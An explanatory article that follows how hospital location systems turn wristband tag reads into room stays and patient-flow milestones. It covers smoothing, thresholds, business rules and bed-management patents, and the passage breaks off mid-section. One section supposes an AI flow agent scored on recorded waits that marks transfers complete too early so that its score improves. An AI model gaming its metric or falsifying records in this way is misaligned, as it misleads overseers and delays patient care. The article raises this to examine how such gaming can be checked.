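# How hospital location systems turn tag signals into patient-flow milestones, and who controls the rules

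## What are location pings and patient-flow milestones?

A real-time location system (RTLS) is a set of wireless tags, sensors and software that shows where tagged people and equipment are inside a building. Hospitals use these systems to find infusion pumps, send help to a nurse who presses an alarm button, and follow patients from room to room. Each time a sensor detects a tag, the system logs a raw read, often called a ping. A patient-flow milestone is a timestamped record of a step in a patient's journey, such as arrival, in room, seen by clinician or discharge. Staff can enter milestones by hand, or, in a hospital with an RTLS, software can work them out from the pings.

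Managing patient flow means getting each patient promptly to the right place for the right treatment (*Application of a Human Factors Systems Approach to Healthcare Control Centres*, 2024). When this goes badly, emergency departments fill up and treatment is delayed. Hospitals therefore want to know when each step in a patient's care happened.

### From wristband to performance figure

A hypothetical patient walks into an emergency department at 10:20, and a clerk registers her. At triage, a nurse fastens a tagged wristband on her and links the tag's number to her name. The tag then transmits that number at intervals. In *Staff and Facility Utilization in Direct Patient Transfer*, Moreira, Furnica and colleagues (2021) tested wristbands on stroke patients at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. Those wristbands reported every few seconds while the tag was moving, and only every five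 minutes once it had been still for some time.

At 10:50 a sensor in treatment room 12 detects the tag. The raw read contains only a tag number, a sensor number, a time and, in many radio systems, a signal strength. *A retrospective study of smart spot, a Bluetooth low‑energy real‑time location system* (Choi, Tugume and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at a hospital in Ibanda, Uganda. Every second, its wall-mounted receivers sent a server the address and signal strength of each Bluetooth beacon in range. A separate table on the server linked beacons to patients.

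Software next turns reads into a location. In the simplest arrangement, it looks up where the sensor that picked up the tag is installed. The Karolinska team fitted sensors in 23 places, from the ambulance bays to the CT rooms, and mapped each sensor to a named location. Other systems calculate a tag's position by comparing the signals that several receivers pick up from it.

The software receives a stream of locations, with gaps and flickers, and groups them into stays, which are continuous periods in one place. To do this, it needs a rule for how long a tag must remain and which gaps to ignore. In this invented hospital, the software waits two minutes, in case the patient is only passing through, and then records her as present from 10:52.

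A further rule turns the stay into a milestone. Because Room 12 is on the hospital's list of treatment rooms and the tag belongs to an emergency patient, the software records "in room, 10:52." Subtracting the arrival time gives a performance figure, in this case 32 minutes from door to room. When averaged or ranked over thousands of visits, these figures describe a department's performance.

The rest of her visit works the same way. She goes for a scan and comes back. At 13:10 a doctor decides to admit her, but no ward bed is free, so she doesn't leave the emergency department until 16:55. Two days later she goes home, and the time of her last milestone may depend on what happens to her wristband. Kamel Boulos and Berry (2012) write in *Real-time locating systems (RTLS) in healthcare* that patient badges sometimes get buried in the bed linen at discharge, and they suggest putting sensors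 with alarms in the laundry chutes.

### How the sensors locate a tag

Kamel Boulos and Berry divide an RTLS into tags, fixed sensors, a location engine that calculates where each tag is, and middleware that passes the result to other hospital software. Some systems show only that a tag is in a wide area, some identify the room or part of a room, and others register a tag as it passes a choke point such as a ward entrance. A system can also locate one tag by its nearness to another, which lets a hospital estimate how long a nurse spent with a patient.

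Five sensing methods account for most of the hospital systems discussed here. The table compares the precision that the vendor Midmark gives in *What's Next for RTLS in Acute Care?* (2025) with the typical figures that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected in *A Testing and Evaluation Framework for Indoor Navigation and Positioning Systems*.

| Method | What the system uses | Midmark | Zhang and colleagues |
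|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared | Invisible light, which needs a clear line of sight | Within 1 m | Up to millimetre level |
| Ultrasound | Travel time of high-frequency sound | Correct room | Up to centimetre level |
| Ultra-wideband | Timing of very short radio pulses | Under 1 m | Up to centimetre level |
| Bluetooth Low Energy | Radio signal strength | Within 3 m | Average error in metres |
| Wi-Fi | Radio signal strength | 5–15 m | 3–10 m |

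The "up to" figures are best cases, and Midmark sells location systems and recommends infrared for patient-care areas, so a given ward may not get the performance shown in either column. *Quantifying Spatial Shadow Zones and Their Association With Hospital Falls* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported a mean error of 0.346 metres for an ultra-wideband system in a working Taiwanese unit, with the tags on mobile workstations. *OpenThread as a tool for localization of devices and patients* (Voß, Cobus and colleagues, 2026) reported a mean error of 3.53 metres with Bluetooth in a German laboratory set up as four hospital rooms. The second study's separate method for assigning a beacon to a room was almost always right for some beacons but wrong up to 40% of the time for another.

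For milestones, identifying the right room matters more than measuring the exact distance. An error of three metres does no harm in the middle of a large hall, but near a wall it can place a patient in the room next door. The Karolinska team chose infrared because Wi-Fi, ultrasound and Bluetooth signals leaked out of the room more often. However, a blanket or sleeve over the wristband blocks infrared light, and the patient drops out of the data until someone uncovers the wristband.

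### The health record and the capacity platform

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital version of a patient's paper chart. It includes diagnoses, test results, medications and clinicians' notes, according to the US government page *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, and authorised staff in different organisations can use it. It often includes milestones too. Midmark advertises a connection that enters milestone times and bed assignments in the EHR, so staff don't have to enter them by hand.

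Hospitals can also fill in those times without tags. The California HealthCare Foundation's *Using Tracking Tools to Improve Patient Flow in Hospitals* (2011) describes systems in which staff enter each move, and systems that infer a patient's location from other events. For example, if the record shows that a patient has just had an X-ray, the patient is probably in radiology. Hospitals can combine these approaches, so two milestones that look alike on a screen may have been recorded in different ways.

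A capacity platform is software that gathers information about beds, patients, cleaning and transport from across the hospital, so staff can see where space is free and where patients are stuck. Humber River Hospital in Toronto runs one in a command centre with a wall of 33 screens. Grosman-Rimon, Wegier and colleagues (2024), in *A command centre implementation before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, report that the platform's inputs include the health record, housekeeping and patient-transport systems, operating-room schedules and an RTLS that follows surgical patients. The platform displays new entries within 30 seconds and forecasts how full the hospital will be over the next 48 hours. GE HealthCare, which supplied the Humber River software, has since launched a product that forecasts bottlenecks 72 hours ahead, according to Pennic (2026) in *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for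 Operations*.

### What hospitals do with milestones

The most immediate use is finding a bed. A bed manager needs to know which patients have left, which rooms need cleaning and who is next in line. Command centres may also apply fixed protocols to these decisions. *Designing Governance Boundaries for Hospital Bed Management* (2026) cautions that the bed counts behind them will look fine even if a patient is placed in an available bed on a ward whose staff are poorly suited to the case.

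Milestones also guide staffing. After Karolinska began sending suspected stroke patients straight to the scanning department, location data showed that nurses' median time with each patient rose from 13 to 22 minutes, while neurologists' fell from 15 to 9. A manager could use those figures to reassign staff. Hospitals can also use the same data to measure individuals. The California HealthCare Foundation mentions automatic reports on how many patients each doctor treated and how long it took, but in the same brief advises hospitals to reassure staff that tracking is not meant to monitor productivity.

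Humber River tracks the 90th-percentile wait for an inpatient bed, the time within which nine in ten patients get one. That wait was 13.0 hours in 2016, 16.3 in 2017, when the command centre opened, and 8.0 in 2021. The pandemic occurred during that period, so the drop is hard to credit to the command centre alone.

Some of these figures are about to become public in the United States. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the country's main public health insurance programmes, has written a new measure of emergency care. Under CMS's *Emergency Care Access & Timeliness (HOQR)*, a visit counts against the hospital if any one of four things happens:

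- the patient waits more than 60 minutes for a treatment room or a similarly private treatment area;
- the patient leaves without an evaluation;
- an admitted patient stays in the emergency department for more than four hours after the decision to admit, which is known as boarding;
- the whole emergency stay lasts more than eight hours.

According to CMS's *Upcoming Emergency Care Access and Timeliness (ECAT) eCQM*, reporting becomes voluntary in January 2027 and compulsory a year later, and affects payments in 2030. A hospital that does not submit its data loses two percentage points of its annual payment increase, according to the billing company Coronis Health's *2026 OPPS Final Rule*. This penalty does not depend on how well the hospital performs, but the government publishes the data on its Care Compare website. The invented patient's visit passes on every count, but narrowly. She boarded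 for three hours and 45 minutes, and the visit would have counted as a failure if the record had put her departure 16 minutes later.

The newest use involves flow agents, which are AI systems that recommend or take actions on beds, rooms, transfers or discharges. A flow agent's operator is the hospital team or company that runs it and is responsible for its results. Flow agents are already on sale, some of them from companies that also sell location systems, as with the "Patient Flow Agent" in *Kontakt.io Unveils Next-Generation AI Solutions to Re-ViVE Care Operations* (2026). Milestones can be part of the information a flow agent acts on. They are also an obvious way to score it, since an agent meant to shorten waits can be judged by whether waits get shorter.

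### Why tags look like a good check on an agent

An agent's score can be unreliable when the agent can write to the records used to calculate it. Suppose a patient-flow agent can mark a bed as clean, a patient as ready or a transfer as complete, and its operator judges it by waiting times calculated from those entries. Marking a transfer complete too early would then improve the score just as a faster transfer would. This can happen even if nobody designed the agent to cheat, as long as it is tuned to reduce the recorded wait and entering "transferred" is easier than finding a porter.

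A wristband offers a second source. The agent can enter a move to ward 6 at 16:55, but the ward's sensors will not normally detect the tag until somebody has taken it there. If the two times are far apart, a supervisor can ask why. Automatic capture is attractive as a check because the evidence comes from physical movement, and an agent with access only to the record cannot produce it by typing.

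Vendors and researchers already make a related case for tags, though it concerns carelessness more than self-interest. *Kontakt.io Releases Guide to Implementing AI in Healthcare Operations* (Pennic, 2026) reports the company's argument that health records developed around billing and after-the-fact documentation, so they contain typing errors and unreviewed copied text and lack real-time context. Kontakt.io has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells sensors meant to address these problems. Choi and colleagues, who ran their own low-cost system, make a similar point that manual entry in poorer health systems depends heavily on individual skill and steady supervision. These points support using tags to reduce errors from tired or hurried typing, but it is harder to say whether tags also guard against a party with a stake in the result.

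### A detection is not yet a milestone

The sensor in room 12 detected a tag at 10:50. "The patient was roomed at 10:52" is a conclusion drawn from that detection. It assumes that the tag was on the patient's wrist and that it was inside the room, not in the corridor. The system can get either of these facts wrong. The conclusion also depends on three rules that somebody chose and can change: room 12 counts as a treatment room, two minutes there is long enough to count as being roomed, and the time recorded is the end of those two minutes, not the beginning.

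Both kinds of claim cause trouble in practice. In about 5% of the Karolinska cases, the movement pattern suggested that a nurse was carrying the patient's tag. Even when the system correctly placed a patient in the CT room, it could not show what clinicians cared about, which was whether anyone had examined her or started treatment there. The team had nurses keep a handwritten logbook to supply the context.

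A hospital disaster exercise illustrates these choices. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* (2026) defines "patient contact" as a staff tag and a patient tag being less than one metre apart for at least one second. A nurse who squeezes past a patient's trolley could meet that definition. If the organisers had required one minute instead of one second, many of the brief contacts would presumably have disappeared from the results, even if everyone had moved in the same way.

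In the Ugandan study, such rules greatly changed how many recorded patient paths matched a route that local staff considered normal. Before any cleaning, only 13.0% matched. Choi and colleagues then deleted room visits shorter than 60 seconds and entries that followed a gap of 12 hours or more, and treated several neighbouring rooms as a single area. The share rose to 73.1%, although the raw reads were the same. A match does not prove that a path is correct, since some children may really have taken an unusual route, and merging rooms makes a match easier to get. Rules like these could raise or lower an agent's score even if the agent had no access to the sensors, and the person who edits them may work for the agent's operator.

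## How does a stream of tag reads become a stay in a room?

Each raw read records only a single detection, so a stay has to be worked out from many reads. *Use of a Real-Time Locating System to Assess Internal Medicine Resident Location* describes badges that send out an infrared pulse every three seconds, and a data file with a row for each detection. Marini (2020), in *Measuring Mobility and Room Occupancy in Clinical Settings*, collected 35 million Bluetooth signals from 66 beacons in the operating ward of a teaching hospital over 30 days.

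Software turns tag reads into stays by smoothing the reads, assigning them to zones, discarding detections that are too brief, joining detections that are close together, working out when the tag has left, and choosing the times to record. Some systems combine two of these steps or do them in a different order, and the order can change the result.

### Missing reads and stray reads

The raw stream is hard to use because it contains missing reads, where no sensor picks up a tag that is in the room, and stray reads, where a sensor picks up a tag that is somewhere else, usually next door.

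The cheapest radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags have no battery and respond only when a reader sends them a radio signal, and readers routinely miss them. *Adaptive Cleaning for RFID Data Streams* (Jeffery, Garofalakis and Franklin, 2006) reports that readers in working installations usually detect only 60–70% of the tags in front of them. In the paper's tests, a reader caught at least 95% of the responses from a single nearby tag. Beyond that range, the rate fell steadily, reaching zero at 15 to 20 feet. With ten tags in range, the rate for nearby tags dropped to about 80%.

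Stray reads are a bigger problem with Bluetooth. Marini placed one receiver in each room of interest and relied on the walls to weaken signals from outside. Signals still reached adjacent rooms through open doors and by bouncing off the walls of larger rooms, so several receivers often picked up the same beacon at once. The receiver in the correct room usually got the strongest signal.

How often a tag transmits also matters. Marini tried beacons that transmitted once, five times and ten times a second. At once a second, too many signals were lost. Ten times a second drained the battery twice as fast as five with no visible benefit, so the team chose five.

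### Sliding windows, the older remedy

The traditional fix for missing reads is a sliding window. The software treats the tag as present if the reader detected it at least once in the last few seconds, even if several other scans in that time missed it.

The lower the read rate, the longer the window needs to be. If each scan detects the tag with probability *p*, and the scans are independent, the chance that *n* scans all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a read rate of 65%, it takes five scans to bring that chance below 1%. At the edge of the reader's range, where the rate might be 10%, it takes 44.

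A window that is too long counts tags as present after they have left, while one that is too short makes tags still in the room seem to leave. Jeffery and colleagues describe this as a tension between completeness and movement. They concluded that no single length works well everywhere, and built a filter called SMURF that adjusts the window for each tag. *Time Series Data Cleaning with Regular and Irregular Time Intervals* (2020) explains that SMURF starts with a window of one scan period and lengthens it in small steps while the reads are too sparse to be reliable. When the pattern of reads suggests that the tag has moved, SMURF cuts the window in half. In tests with changing conditions, SMURF's overall error was less than a third of the best fixed window's.

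Marini instead used a window to smooth the signal strength. A median filter replaces each reading with the middle value of its neighbours, which removes isolated outliers. The team tried windows from 2 to 60 seconds and compared the results with a researcher's log of his or her actual location. Short windows left the signal jumping between rooms, and a 60-second window would miss a staff member's 20-second visit. A 15-second window matched the log best. The team accepted that the system might miss shorter visits and that some recorded moves between rooms would be a few seconds off.

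### Smoothing with a hidden Markov model

Unlike a sliding window, a hidden Markov model takes account of how people move. Musser, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring impact of a quality improvement initiative on glaucoma clinic flow*, used one in a low-cost system at the University of Michigan's eye centre. The system's 23 RFID readers scanned the clinic twice a second for tags on patients and staff. The equipment cost $31,728.

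The model has three parts:

- The hidden state is the room the tag is really in. It is "hidden" because the software sees only the reads.
- The transition probabilities give the chance that a tag in one room at this scan will be in each of the other rooms at the next. Since people usually stay put from one half-second to the next, the chance of remaining in the same room is very high.
- The detection probabilities give the chance of each possible read, including no read at all, when the tag is in a given room. They allow for the fact that the reader in room 6 sometimes picks up a tag in room 5.

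The software then looks for the sequence of rooms that best explains the whole series of reads. To see why this suppresses jumps, suppose a tag has a 99.9% chance of staying in its room between scans and a 0.1% chance of moving next door. When the tag is in room 5, room 5's reader detects it in 80% of scans and room 6's reader detects it in the other 20%. These rates are reversed when the tag is in room 6. The software receives a long run of reads from room 5, then one from room 6, then more from room 5.

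There are two plausible explanations for the odd read:

- The tag stayed in room 5, and the read was stray: 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.2 ≈ 0.2.
- The tag moved to room 6 and came back: 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0000008.

The first is about 250,000 times as likely, so the software keeps the tag in room 5. It can still detect real visits, because each further read from room 6 multiplies the odds in favour of room 6 by four. After ten such reads in a row, which take five seconds at two scans a second, a visit becomes the more likely explanation.

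In this example, the model records a visit next door only if it lasts at least five seconds, although no setting is labeled as a minimum. If 70% of reads came from the correct room instead of 80%, the minimum would rise to 8.5 seconds. Anyone who adjusts these probabilities also changes which short visits the record can include.

The transition probabilities can also reflect the building's layout. Two exam rooms may share a wall but not a door, so a person must use the corridor to get between them. If the model gives a direct move between the rooms a probability near zero, the estimated path is even less likely to jump through the wall.

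A live screen and a later analysis may place a patient in different rooms from the same reads. *Towards Real-Time Data Stream Processing* uses "smoothing" in a narrower sense and distinguishes it from filtering. Filtering estimates the tag's position at each moment from the reads up to that moment, while smoothing also uses later reads. In the example above, five reads in a row from room 6 are enough for a live display to show the patient there. If the next reads all come from room 5, a later analysis will place her in room 5 the whole time.

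The method treats each stray read as an independent error, so it copes well with occasional errors, but a signal that leaks steadily through a thin wall for ten minutes looks just like a ten-minute visit. Musser and colleagues had to exclude one exam room because of persistent interference from next door, and even after smoothing, the system's results differed from those of direct observers about a fifth of the time. Engineers are still developing the approach. *Detección Robusta de Tags RFID usando Hidden Markov Models* (del Río Toledano, Lopez Vicario and Morell, 2025) applies it to tag detection amid noise and interference.

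### Assigning reads to a zone

A hidden Markov model can smooth the reads and choose the room in one operation. Other systems choose the room in a separate step, by looking up each sensor or coordinate in the zone map, the table or floor plan that links it to a named place. At Karolinska, Moreira and colleagues also marked the boundaries between rooms with devices called virtual walls, which were tied to locations just as the room sensors were.

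The lookup is less simple where sensors overlap. *SASE*, by Gyllstrom, Diao and colleagues, describes a research system for processing RFID reads, demonstrated in a simulated shop. If two readers cover the same area, the system deletes the duplicate reads. *On Finding Frequent Patterns in Event Sequences* (2010) uses data from tagged trolleys. A trolley standing where two antennas overlapped produced reads that alternated between them, as if it were rolling back and forth. The researchers replaced each alternating sequence with a new zone, numbered from both antennas, so that antennas 3 and 7 would produce zone 307. This makes the data more precise for a trolley that was standing still, but it would also erase any real trips back and forth.

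Signal strength can also define a zone. Extreme Networks' *Threshold Configuration and Management* is a settings page for a product that tracks visitors' devices at a site. An administrator uses a slider with two knobs to divide devices by signal strength. The software ignores devices below the first knob and treats those between the knobs as outside and those above the second as inside. The administrator can therefore move the site's boundary without editing a floor plan.

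### Dwell threshold, merge window and exit timeout

Once each read has a zone, the software classifies groups of reads as stays, mainly by applying three time limits.

**The dwell threshold** is the shortest time in a zone that counts as a stay or triggers an event. It filters out people who are only passing through and any stray reads left after smoothing. *Nursing Workflow Change in a COVID-19 Inpatient Unit* (Vilendrer, Lough and colleagues, 2022) followed nurses on four wards at Stanford's hospital, using badges that sent a ping every one to three seconds. The location system used a short threshold, recording only events that lasted more than five seconds. Extreme Networks' product uses two dwell thresholds to separate devices that were outside from those that came in briefly and those that stayed. A device below the first threshold counts as outside even if it was in the building.

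**The merge window** is the longest gap between detections that the software treats as part of the same stay. The Stanford badges needed a clear line of sight to a sensor in the room, and a nurse could break it by turning away, so one visit could appear as several short events. Vilendrer and colleagues joined successive events for the same nurse in the same room if they were within 30 seconds of each other.

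*Using a Real-Time Locating System to Evaluate the Impact of Telemedicine* (Patel, Vilendrer and colleagues, 2021) used the same 5-second and 30-second settings in Stanford's emergency department. The study compared staff visits before and after the department switched on a new video-call platform, applying the same rule to both periods. Repeating the analysis with merge windows of 1 and 10 seconds made no significant difference to the findings. Such a comparison can hold steady even if changing the window raises or lowers the count in each period.

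**The exit timeout** is how long a tag must go undetected before the software records that it has left. A live system needs one because it must decide whether the tag has left before it knows whether the tag will come back. Extreme Networks provides one timeout for leaving a zone and another for leaving the site, both in minutes. If the exit timeout is shorter than the merge window, a live screen may show a nurse leaving and returning, while a later analysis shows one unbroken visit.

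These time limits have to suit the tag. The Karolinska wristbands can go five minutes without transmitting, so with Stanford's settings, each read from a sleeping patient would be too brief to count and too far from the next to merge, and the patient would be missing from the record while lying in bed. A hospital that changes its tags, or just how often they transmit, may therefore need to change its time limits too.

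### Which moment becomes the recorded time

The stamping policy determines which moments are recorded as the start and end of a stay. The start could be the first read or the moment the tag met the dwell threshold. The end could be the last read, the moment the exit timeout ran out, or the moment another zone detected the tag. Vilendrer and colleagues used the first and last timestamps of each encounter. SMURF waits for a whole window of reads and then assigns the result to the window's midpoint.

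When a tag appears in a new area, Gyllstrom and colleagues' system ends the old stay and starts the new one at the time of the first read in the new area. This leaves no gaps in the record, but any time the tag goes undetected between areas is counted as part of the old stay. If the patient in the earlier example leaves her emergency room at 16:55 and, after a slow lift ride, a ward sensor first detects her at 17:12, the system records her as being in the emergency room until 17:12. That would take her boarding time past four hours. If the system used the last read in the emergency room instead, the stay would end at 16:55.

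In the same system, a raw read contains only a tag number and a reader number. The software adds the time afterwards, in whatever unit the configuration specifies. If that unit were a minute, nobody could later recover the seconds.

### The procedure in pseudocode

The following pseudocode combines the steps. Names in capitals are settings that somebody has to choose. `NORMAL_GAP` is the longest gap to expect between reads of a tag in clear view, which would be a few seconds for the Stanford badges.

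```
for each tag:
    reads  = SMOOTH(raw_reads[tag])
    points = [(r.time, ZONE_MAP[r.sensor]) for r in reads]

    # a run is a series of reads in one zone
    # with no gap longer than NORMAL_GAP
    runs = split_into_runs(points, NORMAL_GAP)
    runs = [r for r in runs
            if r.last - r.first > DWELL_THRESHOLD]

    stays = []
    for r in runs:                       # in time order
        if stays and r.zone == stays[-1].zone
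           and r.first - stays[-1].last <= MERGE_WINDOW:
            stays[-1].last = r.last      # same stay continues
        else:
            stays.append(r)              # new stay

    for s in stays:
        if seen_elsewhere_after(s)
           or now - s.last >= EXIT_TIMEOUT:
            save(tag, s.zone, START_STAMP(s), END_STAMP(s))
```

This version applies the dwell threshold before the merge window. At Stanford, the location system likewise dropped short events before the analysts merged the rest. Other software could merge first.

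### One trace, several records

Suppose a sensor in a patient's room detects a nurse's badge from 0 to 20 seconds, loses it until 45 seconds, and then detects it again until 300 seconds. Every row of this table uses these same reads.

| Settings | Recorded stays |
|---|---|
| 30-second merge window | One stay of 300 seconds |
| 20-second merge window | Two stays, of 20 and 255 seconds |
| 20-second merge window, 30-second dwell threshold | One stay of 255 seconds, starting at 45 |
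| 30-second dwell threshold first, then 30-second merge window | One stay of 255 seconds, starting at 45 |
| 30-second merge window first, then 30-second dwell threshold | One stay of 300 seconds, starting at 0 |

The first two rows differ in how many times the nurse came in. They also differ in how long she was there, because the 300-second stay includes 25 seconds when no sensor detected her. She may have been in the room with her back to the sensor, or she may have left to fetch something and returned. The trace fits both accounts, and the merge window determines which one is recorded without any further evidence.

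The last two rows use the same settings but apply them in a different order. If the software applies the threshold first, it deletes the first 20 seconds of the stay before the merge rule can attach them to the rest. The nurse's recorded arrival is then 45 seconds later than in the other row. Reproducing a system's output therefore requires knowing the order of its steps as well as its settings.

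The recorded end of the stay can also vary. With an exit timeout of 60 seconds, the software closes the stay at 360 seconds and records the departure at either 300 or 360 seconds, depending on the stamping policy.

### What counts as an encounter

Hospitals and researchers often also count encounters between staff and patients. The Stanford studies and the German disaster exercise in *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* counted different things as encounters.

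The Stanford studies counted an encounter when a staff badge was in a patient's room for more than five seconds, and merged stays separated by gaps of up to 30 seconds. Patients wore no tags. For the ward study, the researchers used the health record to identify rooms that had a patient at midnight, so they could still count an encounter if a nurse entered while the patient was away for a scan. In the German exercise, both people wore tags. The system recorded their positions every half-second and counted a contact when they were less than a metre apart for at least one second.

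The table applies the two definitions to some invented events.

| What happens | Stanford | German exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse adjusts a pump three metres from the patient for two minutes | Encounter | No contact |
| A doctor walks beside a patient's trolley in the corridor for ten seconds | No encounter | Contact |
| A nurse steps into the room, touches the patient's shoulder and is gone after four seconds | No encounter | Contact |
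| A nurse leaves the bedside for 20 seconds and returns | One encounter | One or two contacts, as the definition has no rule for gaps |

The German team logged 536 contacts, an average of 7.1 for each tracked staff member, in an exercise that lasted almost three and a half hours. On the Stanford ward that later took COVID-19 patients, the average before the pandemic was 22.4 encounters per day shift. Comparing hourly rates from the two studies would mean little because they defined contact differently. Musser and colleagues used a third definition in Michigan, where time with a provider began when the system detected the patient and a provider in the same exam room.

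Some published figures are given without a definition of a visit. *Enhancing Nurse Rounding Performance and Patient Satisfaction using Real Time Location System* (Li, Tanaka and Ha, 2025) reports that units at a Florida hospital reached about 90% compliance with a policy that nurses see each patient at least once an hour by day and once every two hours at night. The methods section gives no minimum length for a visit, so a reader can't tell whether a three-second look round the door counted.

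### What disappears when software drops short events

Researchers can revisit a rule if they apply it to stored data. Patel and colleagues could try three merge windows because the location system had saved the separate events before any merging. They could not have tried a two-second dwell threshold, because the system never logged events of five seconds or less.

Dropping short events before merging can also erase a long visit. Suppose a nurse spends ten minutes with a patient, but a piece of equipment blocks most of the view between her badge and the sensor, which detects the badge for only four seconds out of every 20. If the software merged first, the 30-second window would join these detections into one stay of almost ten minutes, but if it drops short events first, it removes them all and the record looks the same as if nobody had come.

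Dropping short events can also make a stay look more continuous than it was. Suppose a nurse in room 5 steps into room 6 for four seconds to silence an alarm and is back within half a minute. The software deletes the visit to room 6, and the merge rule then joins the time before and after it into one uninterrupted stay in room 5. The missing visit would matter to anyone using the data to count how often staff carried an infection risk between rooms, or how many gowns and gloves they needed.

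Nobody can estimate these losses from the stored data, because the system keeps no count of what it dropped. A ward with hardly any short events and a ward with thousands may produce the same file. Other kinds of data cleaning also remove information. In the trolley study, the researchers reduced each series of repeated reads in one zone to a single entry, which removed the evidence of how patchy detection was during the series.

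Marini's team instead stored the time and strength of every signal. The 15-second filter excluded short visits from the analysis, but their signals remained on the server, so anyone with access could apply a different filter. One month of data from one ward filled 35 million rows. A hospital that stores only finished stays keeps far less data, but if it later finds that its dwell threshold was too high, it can change the setting for future patients but can't correct the times it has already recorded.

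## How does a stay in a room become a recorded milestone?

Software uses business rules to turn stays into milestones such as "exam complete" or "discharged". A business rule is a condition on a stay, often combined with other data such as a doctor's order or a bed assignment.

The simplest rules need only two facts: what the tag is attached to and what type of room it is in. The vendor Kontakt.io explains how to write such rules in *Set entity status rules for a room type*. An administrator picks a type of room, a type of person or equipment, and the status that the software should assign when it finds one in the other. The rule then applies to every room that the hospital has matched to that type. The help page gives these examples, among others:

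| Tag | Type of room | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Nurse station | At Nurse Station |
| Nurse | Patient room | With Patient |
| Nurse | Medication room | Retrieving Supplies |
| Nurse | Break room | On Break |
| Infusion pump | Clean utility room | Ready for Use |
| Infusion pump | Patient room | In Use |

"At Nurse Station" only restates the location, but the other nurse statuses are guesses about what the nurse is doing. Under these rules, a nurse restocking gloves in an empty patient room is recorded as "With Patient", and a switched-off pump in the corner is recorded as "In Use".

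### Rules that use history, company and time

More elaborate rules also take account of where a patient has been and who is nearby. In a US patent application, Bhavani and Kulkarni (2009), in *Patient flow management and analysis using location tracking*, describe software that gives each patient a planned series of states, such as registration, waiting room, nurse's examination, doctor's examination and check-out. The patient moves to a new state when her tag reaches a "trigger location" or has been there for a minimum time. Staff can also change the state by pressing a button on their own tags. One of the examples amounts to this rule:

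- If a patient's tag has been in the waiting room for 30 minutes, and the patient's current state is "registration", then change the state to "waiting room".

If a patient registers in two minutes and sits down, the software won't show her as waiting until half an hour after she sits down. Unless the software backdates the change, her recorded wait will be 30 minutes too short.

Other examples involve more guesswork. If a patient's tag was near a nurse's and is now near a doctor's, the software infers that the nurse's examination has ended and the doctor's has begun. If a patient has been in the MRI room for over an hour, it infers that the scan is more than 80% done. Bhavani and Kulkarni call these inferences reasonable and suggest that they could make human input unnecessary after check-in. The inferences will often be right, but the doctor may have come in only to ask the nurse a question,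 and the patient may have spent most of the hour waiting for an engineer to restart the scanner.

The trigger location can cover a wide area. In one of the application's drawings, it is a circle with a five-metre radius around a detector, and the patient's location is a circle of the same size around her tag. The two locations coincide as soon as the circles overlap, which can happen when the tag is almost ten metres from the detector. If the detector is at the prescription desk, a patient walking past on her way to the toilet could enter the "prescription retrieval" state unless the system applies a dwell threshold.

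The same kind of detection can also lead to different records. Kontakt.io's guide *Patient Tracking Tools* (2024) describes a boundary that alerts security when a patient at risk of wandering off crosses it. With different settings, the same function reports that a patient leaving the imaging department is ready for transport back to her room. The guide adds that hospitals rush configuring these rules more often than any other installation step.

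### The bed rules in TeleTracking's patent

*Hospital Bed Event Notification* (Acharya, Barrett and colleagues, 2020) sets out rules for deciding when a patient has taken or left a bed. It is a US patent, filed in 2013 and owned by TeleTracking, a Pittsburgh company that sells bed-management software. The patent addresses a common delay in hospital registration systems, which generally show that a patient has left only after somebody types it in, sometimes several hours later. Until then, the bed looks occupied and nobody comes to clean it.

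The patent's design connects four systems. The registration system holds the patient's details, the order system holds doctors' instructions, the RTLS reports the tag's location, and the bed-management system updates the bed's status. Typically, the hospital provides the first two and a vendor provides the other two.

One way to register a departure is a drop box. A nurse or porter takes the tag off the patient and puts it in a box at the exit of the hospital or of a department such as the surgical suite. A sensor detects tags inside the box but not outside it. The rule is short:

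- If a patient's tag is in a discharge drop box, then mark the patient's bed as vacated and in need of cleaning.

The software may also check for a discharge order, but in this version it doesn't have to. A nurse who drops the tag in the box is recording her own judgement that the patient has left, just as she would by clicking "discharged", and the sensor adds little more than the time.

The patent's alternative needs no such act. Hospital staff designate certain places, such as the main exit, as discharge locations, and the software applies a rule with two conditions:

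- If a patient's tag is at a discharge location, and the order system contains a discharge order for that patient, then record the patient as discharged and mark the bed as in need of cleaning.

Without a discharge order, the software changes nothing, so a patient who walks to the front door to meet a visitor keeps her bed. Because the order comes from a doctor and the location comes from a sensor, a single mistake is less likely to produce a false discharge.

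Arrivals need more care, because a patient may pass through several rooms that contain beds. The patent offers two rules:

- If a patient's tag is at a bed, and staff have already assigned that bed to the patient, then mark the bed as occupied.
- If a patient's tag has been at a bed for longer than a threshold time, and the system does not show another patient in that bed, then mark the bed as occupied by this patient.

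The threshold may differ for admissions and transfers. The software treats a patient who already has a bed elsewhere as a transfer, and any other patient as an admission. The patent gives no figure for the threshold and no reason for the difference. A hospital might choose a longer threshold for transfers, since a patient who already has a bed may only be visiting.

A ward sensor first detects the patient from the earlier example at 17:12. If she goes straight to her assigned bed, the software can mark it as occupied at once. If the nurses put her in the next bed because the call button on the first is broken, and the threshold is ten minutes, the software won't mark that bed as occupied until 17:22. If the system still shows the previous patient in that bed, for instance because it missed their departure, it won't record her there at all.

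The patent's numbered claims, which define what it legally protects, differ from this description. In claim 1, the threshold only blocks an update. The software leaves the bed's status unchanged if staff have not assigned the bed to the patient and she has been there for less than the threshold. Claim 1 also has the software discharge a patient whose tag reaches a discharge location, without mentioning an order. Only narrower claims that build on claim 1 include the order. The patent therefore covers systems whether or not they check for an order, and a hospital cannot tell from the patent which kind it has bought.

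### Three possible times for one discharge

TeleTracking sells a product, AutoDischarge, that addresses the same delay. According to the company's *Capacity IQ® AutoDischarge* (2024), relying on late registration data or nurses' paperwork can reduce available bed capacity by as much as 20%. The company adds that the patients staff fail to discharge properly in the system are often those who leave without a porter. Its sales pitch in *How Health Systems can Improve Bed Capacity with AutoDischarge* (2023) is that a hospital short of beds probably has empty ones that its software shows as occupied.

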